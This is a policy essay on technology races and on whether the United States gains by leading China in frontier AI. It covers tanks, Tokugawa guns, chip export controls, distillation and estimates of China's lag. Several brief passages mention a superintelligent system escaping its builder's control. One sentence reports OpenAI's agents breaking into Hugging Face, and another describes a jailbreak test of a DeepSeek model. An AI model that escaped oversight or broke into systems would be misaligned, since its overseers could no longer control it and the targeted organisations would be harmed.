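Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, on the Somme on 15 September 1916. They were so unreliable that about a third of the 49 available failed to reach the starting line. Germany built only about 20 during the war, and the Treaty of Versailles then banned it from having any. Britain also led for some years in thinking about how to use tanks. In 1927 it set up an experimental force on Salisbury Plain to learn how tanks, infantry and artillery could fight together on the move, but disbanded it after two seasons.

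During the ban, German officers studied foreign manuals, argued about the lessons of the war and held exercises with cars dressed up as tanks. They could learn only so much from mock tanks, and from 1929 to 1933 they also trained with real ones at a secret school near Kazan, in the Soviet Union. Germany set up its first three armoured divisions in 1935, after Hitler had rejected the treaty's limits.

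Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,400 tanks against roughly 4,000 Allied ones. Many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than the German ones. But in most French tanks the commander also had to load and fire the gun, and few had a good radio. The Germans put radios in their tanks and gathered them into ten divisions, each with its own infantry, artillery and engineers. They crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the English Channel a week later.

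With the tank, understanding the technology best therefore seems to have mattered more than inventing it, but it does not fully explain Germany's victory. *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, by the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, argues that Germany had no long-prepared plan for a lightning war. The campaign was a gamble that succeeded partly because commanders at the front ignored orders to halt and partly because the French had sent their best mobile troops north into Belgium. Germany's advantage also did not last, because within a few years the Soviet Union and the United States had learned to use tanks in the same way and could build far more of them.

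Both sides will find it harder to use this case as evidence about slowness. Germany fell behind because other countries forced it to, but still came out ahead because it used the time well. Britain and France were free to build and experiment, but they wasted much of that freedom.

### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Guns helped a few warlords unify the country. The Tokugawa family, which ruled from 1603, then restricted gun-making to licensed smiths and, in the 1630s, cut off most contact with Europe. Among Europeans, only the Dutch could still trade, from an island in Nagasaki harbour.

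Noel Perrin made this history famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He thought Japan probably had more guns than any other country in the late 1500s and then went back to the sword, partly because warriors despised a weapon that let a peasant kill them. Perrin was writing with nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a society could give up a technology.

Later historians have found that Japan never really gave up guns. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes farmers who used them to keep boar and deer off their crops. In some places the villagers owned more guns than the local lord's soldiers. The lords kept their armouries too. Japan did stop improving its guns, and the simplest explanation is that it had no wars to fight for more than 200 years. Its soldiers still used matchlocks, which they fired with a burning cord, long after European armies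 had stopped using them.

Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships on 8 July 1853 and demanded that Japan open relations with the United States. He returned with a larger squadron in early 1854, and Japan signed a treaty that March. Under further treaties in 1858, Japan lost control of its import duties and the right to try most foreigners in its own courts. It did not fully regain control of its duties until 1911. Better muskets would not have prevented this, because Perry had steamships and guns that fired explosive shells, and Japan had no industry that could match them.

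The government in Edo had followed China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and the Dutch had told it in 1852 that an American expedition was coming. But a few years' warning could not make up for two centuries without industrial development. Japan did catch up quickly once it decided to. A new government took power in 1868, hired foreign engineers and officers, and won a war against Russia in 1905. Holding back had suited Japan well for a long time because no one was both strong enough and interested enough to cross the ocean and challenge it.

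### The cases side by side

| Case | Built first | Understood best | Held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | United States | United States, with Soviet physicists close behind | Neither side in development; the United States did not attack while it had a monopoly | The lead lasted four years and won few concessions |
| Satellites, 1955–1958 | Soviet Union | About equal | United States, which put science before speed | Little military loss, but a public panic and the founding of ARPA |
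| Biological weapons, 1969–1992 | Several countries by the 1940s | Unclear; the Soviet Union did far more work on weapons after 1969 | United States | The Soviet Union cheated for two decades, with no known attack on the United States |
| Tank, 1916–1940 | Britain | Germany by 1940 | Germany, under a treaty imposed on it | Germany defeated France in six weeks, but its rivals caught up |
| Firearms in Japan, 1543–1853 | China, centuries earlier | Japan was among the best around 1600; Western countries were far ahead by 1853 | Japan | A long peace, then unequal treaties and a rapid recovery |

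Being first mattered less than people imply when they talk about technology races. Understanding mattered more, but countries often lacked an understanding of other people. Three mistakes came from this, not from building too slowly: Groves misjudged Stalin, Eisenhower misjudged the American public, and American intelligence missed the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme.

How dangerous it was to hold back depended on what else protected the country. Eisenhower had missiles and bombers, and Nixon had nuclear weapons. Japan had an ocean, which stopped being enough once other countries had steamships. Slowness can therefore protect a country, but only one that has another good defence.

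### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American government owned its atomic bombs and biological weapons, so a president could decide what to do with them. Private companies build frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers. According to AI Frontiers, investors in Stargate, a private American project to build data centres, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, while the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. Nixon could end the biological weapons programme with a memorandum partly because nobody was making money from it. A president who wanted to stop an AI model would face companies, investors and users with a great deal to lose.

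AI is also easier to steal. Fuchs could hand over a drawing of the bomb, but not the factories that made the nuclear material. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a thief who copies it has the finished product, although running it on a large scale still takes a lot of chips. An AI lead may therefore last less than four years. Training the next model is more like the nuclear case, because a follower cannot copy a data centre.

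It is also harder to tell when a follower has caught up. Gordin points out that the forecasters of the 1940s had to watch only one rival and one device, whose workings they already knew, and still failed. Many of them said "five years" without making clear whether they meant a first test, a working stockpile or a bomb that could reach America. AGI forecasters do not agree on what would count as having AGI, and companies keep much of the evidence secret.

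The most important difference is that AI might act on its own. A bomb is used only when someone decides to drop it, but AI Frontiers argues that a superintelligent system could escape the control of the country that built it. The nearest parallel in the five cases is Sverdlovsk, where anthrax developed as a weapon killed people it was supposed to defend. But the anthrax had no goals and could not resist being cleaned up. Stalin, Eisenhower and Nixon never had to consider whether a weapon might act against their orders, so we can learn little from their choices about the danger that most worries supporters of slowdown.

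## What does a country gain by being first at the frontier?

The United States won few concessions while it alone had the atomic bomb, but many people expect a lead in AI to be worth much more. They think the leading country could overpower its rivals, or at least find dangerous capabilities before those rivals do and set rules that others have to follow. These gains need leads of very different lengths. A few months may be enough to fix the flaws in a web browser, but probably not to disarm a nuclear power.

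### Dominating rivals

The largest possible gain is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term to mean the ability to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). This is far more than having the strongest army, since the United States could not attack Russia or China today without risking nuclear retaliation.

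Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that AI could give the leading country a military advantage in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, he argued, they will speed up their own development, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will soon follow. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could then fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. Better sensors would find nuclear submarines, drones the size of mice would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

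Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

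Being first by a few months makes a country much more secure only if that small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. If the follower is six months behind and the ability of AI systems to do research doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, they are eight times as good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an even stronger version, in which better AI keeps making research faster, so the gap keeps growing even if the follower never slows down.

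A country also has to turn its lead in capability into a lead in power, and here the Gulf War is a poor comparison. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a country with a brilliant drone design still has to make a million drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Aschenbrenner answers that hacking needs no factories, so a superintelligent system might shut down an enemy's forces before anyone had built many new weapons. That is possible, but Fearon's objection that nobody could rehearse such a strike applies here too.

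The argument also assumes that the leader can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect AI to wipe out humanity largely agree with people like Aschenbrenner about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree with them about whether anyone will control it.

### Finding dangers first

Early warning is a more modest benefit, and there is already some evidence for it. If a developer at the frontier discovers that its new model can do something dangerous, it can restrict access and warn the people who maintain the systems at risk, so that they can repair those systems before anyone else has a model as good. This works only if the repairs take less time than rivals need to catch up.

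In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

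These are a company's claims about its own product, and the number of bugs fixed does not measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. Firefox is also an easy case, because its developers can send a repair to millions of computers within days, whereas a water company with 20-year-old control systems cannot repair them that quickly.

The time for repairs may be short. In June 2026, according to CyberScoop, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, even though AI companies were trying to restrict them.

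Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, is a harder test. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, published a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They said American developers of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. But they expect criminals and hostile states to get these capabilities eventually, and want banks, hospitals and power companies to upgrade before then.

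Two days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a way for a future quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind two new encryption standards faster than earlier methods. It is faster only for keys much longer than anyone uses, so it does not threaten real systems. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces a post in which the company said it still considered the two standards among the strongest available, but had less long-term confidence in the mathematics they share.

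The companies may know more than they have published. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and could not yet give all the details.

In this case, even a warning of a year or two may be too short. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some military and intelligence equipment may be difficult or impossible to update, so its owners would have to replace it. Upgrades also can't protect data that a foreign government has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can decrypt it.

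The main advantage of being first is learning about a danger before other countries do and deciding how much to tell them. The leader also takes on a new risk, because somebody could steal the discovery. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that this risk applies to any code-breaking method the laboratories find. Once a government issues a public warning, China's banks can upgrade their encryption as easily as America's.

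### Setting the rules

Anthropic argues that the countries that build the best AI will shape the rules and norms for everyone else. It describes two possible scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports, stopped Chinese companies from copying American models and helped democracies adopt AI faster. Democracies are 12 to 24 months ahead and set the norms. In the other, the United States has left the gaps in its controls open, and China has caught up or moved ahead. Authoritarian governments shape the norms and use the best models to repress people on a huge scale.

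According to Anthropic, if the United States had a large lead, customers abroad would choose the better American models and get their safeguards too. American companies would feel less pressure to skip safety tests, and Washington could negotiate with Beijing from a position of strength. American and Chinese safeguards do seem to differ. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

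Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would profit from the export controls it recommends. It concedes that China could make up for less capable models by selling cheap ones around the world and adopting AI faster at home. A country second at the frontier might then have more influence over how people use AI than the country that is first.

A lead also helps a country shape rules for AI, but only if it wants rules. The United States was ahead in 2023, when governments at a summit in Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but the declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again. In September 2026, according to The Conversation, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Anthropic wants the United States to use its lead to shape rules for AI, and Trump was turning down that opportunity.

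### The political case for speed

The Trump administration usually makes the case for being first much more simply, as in "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which doesn't specify what the winner gets. A January 2025 executive order is only slightly more specific and contains a promise to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

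David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, gave a more practical reason. After DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, Sacks posted that the race would be very competitive, and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety because China would obviously not restrict its companies in the same way. He was wrong about China, where binding rules on generative AI had been in force since 2023. Its regulators held up a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu for about six months while they assessed its security.

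Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, makes the most careful version of the argument. He told a conference in September 2026 that because AI improves exponentially, a country that falls behind will find it much harder to catch up. He said that by staying ahead, the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reports. Supporters of a slowdown also want more time for defence, but Cairncross hopes to gain it by developing AI faster than China.

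### Does the lead last long enough?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the administration's reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he describes it as a bet that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any safety rule, so a country can win first and fix any problems later. This reasoning depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri thinks are false: that the lead lasts, that safety rules slow companies down, and that being first adds more security than rushed systems take away.

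His best evidence is about how quickly leads shrink. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in a public ranking, although the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power. But the ranking is based on which answers people prefer, and a model that chats almost as well may be much worse at hacking. The figures are also nearly two years old.

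Anthropic does not deny that the gap is small, but it blames American policy. It thinks Chinese laboratories have kept up by getting around the export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA and two other agencies also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic believes the United States could stay one to two years ahead if it stopped both practices, because China makes so few advanced chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

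If Anthropic is right, the lead depends more on security than on speed. A laboratory that works faster without improving its security gives its rivals better models to copy. Protecting a model from a determined government is also very hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means being able to stop the best-equipped state hackers. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AGI, unless American laboratories became far more secure.

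Abiri is less convincing when he argues that safety rules need not slow anyone down. He points out that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that reforming a review can make it faster, but having no review would be faster still. The six-month delay to Baidu's chatbot is also evidence against his argument, because six months is a long time when the leader is, by Anthropic's estimate, "at least several months" ahead.

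He accepts that even a short lead could be worth the risk if the country used it to secure its infrastructure, set standards or make a breakthrough in defence. The repairs to Firefox are a small example of such a benefit. But they happened because Anthropic tested its model and then held it back from the public. A company that released every new model immediately would give it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and would lose the early warning it gained by being first.

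### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether a purely selfish country should race to AGI. They doubt that a slight lead would let anyone dominate. If AI develops through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it might not be able to dominate one at level 29. A leader would have to get a long way ahead, which is difficult when followers can copy its models and each further step at the frontier costs more than the last.

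They model the choice as a game between two countries and score each outcome for each country. A higher score is better for that country, and only the order of the scores matters, not their size.

| Outcome for a country | As supporters of racing see it | With the dangers of a race included | With doubts about dominance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
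| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of racing see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2 each, though each would score 3 if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because haste makes accidents, nuclear crises and loss of control more likely. They also lower the score for racing alone to 3, since it may not bring dominance. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, since it scores 3 either way.

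This result is weaker than it may seem. Even with the final scores, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a nervous government would still race. The paper does not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, on the grounds that no government can be certain of this. It argues that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and can also offer agreements or threaten retaliation. A footnote adds that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, holding back could be right even when the other side races.

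In 2025 they could also argue that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. They feared that an American push to build AGI first would start a race. Trump's speeches have since made it harder to argue that the United States is not racing, although his language alone does not show how China will respond.

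The leader also risks being attacked before it secures its advantage. If China believed that the United States would soon be able to disarm it, it would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb American data centres first. This danger grows as American dominance looks more likely. Partly to prevent a desperate attack, Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China would have to trust that promise just as it was losing the power to enforce it.

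Aschenbrenner's best reply to these doubts is that AI may start to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous one. Nobody can rule this out. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the same speed would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have won. Aschenbrenner takes that danger seriously too. He thought the leader might have to stop for six months at the most critical stage to make sure its systems were safe, so he wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead this way. He wrote that a two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

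## What can a follower do, and what does it lose?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be two years ahead of China. Most recent estimates put China about half a year behind, although it has far fewer chips. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about the dangers of AI, researchers think that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind. Chinese companies make up much of the difference by learning from American ones.

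### How followers catch up

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, and sometimes it helps just to know that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. But a new training run may take three months, and the leader keeps making progress in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves.

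Followers can also download open-weight models. This no longer helps China much against the United States, because the strongest ones are now China's own, and American companies can study them too. Chinese laboratories benefit from releasing their models because outsiders work on them for free. The technology executive Alvin Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that openness lets the laboratories "enlist the global AI community".

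Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is more controversial. Companies often do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying that gets around the provider's controls on behalf of a foreign adversary. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

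Nobody knows exactly how much distillation helps. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that it closes about half the gap, which is equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Epoch AI thinks it could save a company several times its computing power, but probably not ten times, which is roughly the disadvantage many Chinese companies face. The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation is useful but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. These views are fairly close, since distillation could save China several months without being the main reason its models improve.

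Distillation also works only on models that the follower can query. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which made the model much harder to copy. And a follower cannot overtake the leader by imitation alone.

The United States still has an advantage in hiring AI researchers, though a smaller one than before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. But The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

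Spies could bypass all of this by stealing a finished model, but China would still need chips to run it.

### Chips: bought, smuggled and rented

80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that make the most advanced chips, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped it from selling these machines to China. China also cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving quickly but still faced major bottlenecks.

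China therefore relies on the United States, the country it is trying to catch. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies get these chips in three ways.

**Buying.** In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had shipped. Beijing had told Chinese companies to hold off buying them, to protect its own chip industry. The companies instead bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just below the export limits.

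A follower can smuggle chips. One network relabeled top Nvidia AI chips with an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth.

**Renting** is the largest channel, because for years American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using them in data centres abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

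On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against such rentals. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, on its Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American technology. It is too early to say how much difference these steps will make, but an earlier one worked quite well. After Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's supply of AI chips, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent.

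The export controls seem to keep China behind without widening the gap. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and expects China to stay three to six months behind. Epoch AI also doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the gap depends on how many chips China can make for itself.

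### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of China's lag in AI measure how long ago an American model was as good as China's best model is now. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), uses a similar method but includes tests it has not made public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), measures Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026.

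| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on a combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields, including hacking and mathematics | 8 months |
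| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models, on hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| 80,000 Hours, November 2026 | Best Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across open models, which trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That is a fair worry about a government agency,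 but CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. CAISI (2026) also reported a smaller gap for a later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and roughly matched an American model from the previous December.

The lag also depends on the length of the task. On short hacking exercises, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with American models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

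When Kimi K3 appeared, some people concluded that the gap had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) drew that conclusion, as did Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who is quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* K3 was less than two months behind on a popular index run by the company Artificial Analysis. But scaling01 points out that this index gives a lot of weight to short coding problems and to work by AI agents, and that K3 did much worse at advanced mathematics.

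K3 was also much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so about 20 times. China may therefore have nearly caught up in everyday usefulness while staying well behind in hacking, which matters more for security.

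Some reports give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web cites 2.7 per cent from Stanford University, and its article *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence for the 6 per cent figure. These are differences in test scores, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

A government considering a slowdown needs to forecast how long China would take to match today's best American model. scaling01 extends recent trends to estimate that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April 2026 release. This is longer than the gap seen with past models because Mythos was an unusually large jump. The estimate is rough because it relies on a handful of models and an estimated score for Mythos.

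### What the follower gains and loses

Chinese models are often far cheaper to use. AISI calculated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices attract users around the world, but they bring in little money to develop the next model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

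A follower can also learn from the leader's accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese laboratories could read the published reports and check their own test environments without suffering an attack themselves. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist writing in The Korea Times, argues that if China can copy every major American breakthrough, a permanent race to build more powerful AI will end in disaster. He is right that such a race would give the United States no lasting safety, but a few months' lead can still allow time for repairs, as it did with Firefox.

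The follower doesn't get that time. China had no model comparable to Mythos Preview, so its banks and power companies had to rely on whatever Americans chose to publish. China also cannot see how good the unreleased American models are, so it may overestimate or underestimate the danger.

China also depends on American chips, and Washington can tighten the supply at any time. Beijing's instruction not to buy H200s suggests it will accept slower progress now to escape this dependence later.

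A follower's bargaining position is usually weak. It has less to offer in talks about limiting the most dangerous systems, since it isn't building them, and a freeze would leave it permanently second. China is in a better position than most followers because it is close behind, so the United States could not expect any limit on frontier AI to last long if China refused to join.

### Is it better to invent or to adopt?

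The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that latecomers have advantages. Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain and could adopt modern machinery that had taken British firms decades to develop. Both grew quickly once they found a way to pay for it, Germany through large banks and Russia through the state.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that this no longer works for advanced weapons. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build its own version of Britain's revolutionary battleship, HMS Dreadnought. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Modern weapons are so complex that much of the knowledge needed to build them comes from engineers' experience and cannot be stolen with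 the blueprints.

Each theory fits part of the AI industry. Companies can learn a lot about building a good model by studying a better model's answers, much as Gerschenkron would expect. But nobody can work out how to build ASML's machines from the chips they make.

A country that copies a technology may still use it badly. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that countries benefit from a military innovation only if they can afford it and are willing to reorganise their forces around it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using carriers more effectively. Jeffrey Ding argues similarly about economies as a whole in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he says the United States overtook Britain largely because it trained enough engineers to spread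 new machinery through many industries, even though other countries were often ahead in invention.

In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, published by the American think tank the Stimson Center, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply Ding's theory to AI. They argue that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most factories, hospitals and banks, so the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one with the best model. They think China may already be years ahead in using AI widely. It has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and 18 fully automated port terminals, and 260 of its hospitals use DeepSeek. They add that the Chinese public trusts AI more, and they want Western governments to earn similar trust by testing AI systems rigorously.

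The article's general point is convincing, but its evidence about China is not. Robots and automated ports do not need frontier AI. The article says that 40 per cent of American and European firms use AI but gives no comparable figure for Chinese firms. Ding himself argued in 2023 that China was worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them.

AI may also break the historical pattern if it speeds up its own development, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Latecomers had decades to adopt the steam engine because it could not be used to design a better one. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the leading companies' gains from using AI in their own research were perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", though it thought they probably would be within a few years.

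The gap shows little sign of such a break so far, since most estimates for 2026 are no larger than the seven-month average of earlier years. The trends of individual companies are more worrying for a follower. scaling01 calculates that Anthropic's score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by about 14. Without the estimated score for Mythos, Anthropic's rate falls to 18, still the fastest.

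For now, adopting AI widely probably does more for a country's economic strength than being first to the best model. Being first matters more in work where a slightly weaker model fails completely, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and Klaassen and McDonald allow for such exceptions in some military uses. If AI research begins to accelerate itself, these exceptions could become the norm, and a country that had adopted last year's model everywhere might face a rival with a far stronger one.

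### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most countries cannot build models even close to the frontier, but they can still learn about AI without building it. Britain's government, for example, tests other countries' models, and assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. Testing closed models depends on the goodwill of the companies that own them. Researchers need no permission to test open-weight models, and can study their inner workings as well as their answers. By AISI's figures for hacking, a small country could examine abilities only four to seven months behind the frontier if it could pay for the chips to run the models.

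Open-weight models also make such a country less dependent on foreign suppliers, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. But criminals can keep their copies too, and can strip out the safeguards.

Countries with large markets can shape AI through rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever they are based. This influence depends on how much developers want to sell in the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that could process images from the EU because the rules were too unpredictable, and Europeans went without them. A small country acting alone would have much less influence.

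A position in the supply chain can give even a small country some power, but it also attracts pressure from larger ones. The Netherlands could do more than almost any other country to speed up or slow down Chinese chipmaking, yet it restricted ASML's sales after lobbying by Washington. Malaysia also changed its export rules under American pressure. Governments that host data centres can also find out who is using them. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, so the Norwegian government could ask what the company is training there, even though no Norwegian company builds frontier models.

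## What is the security case for slowing down deliberately?

A country that builds the most capable AI before anyone else is also the first to face whatever goes wrong with it. The case for slowing down starts from there:

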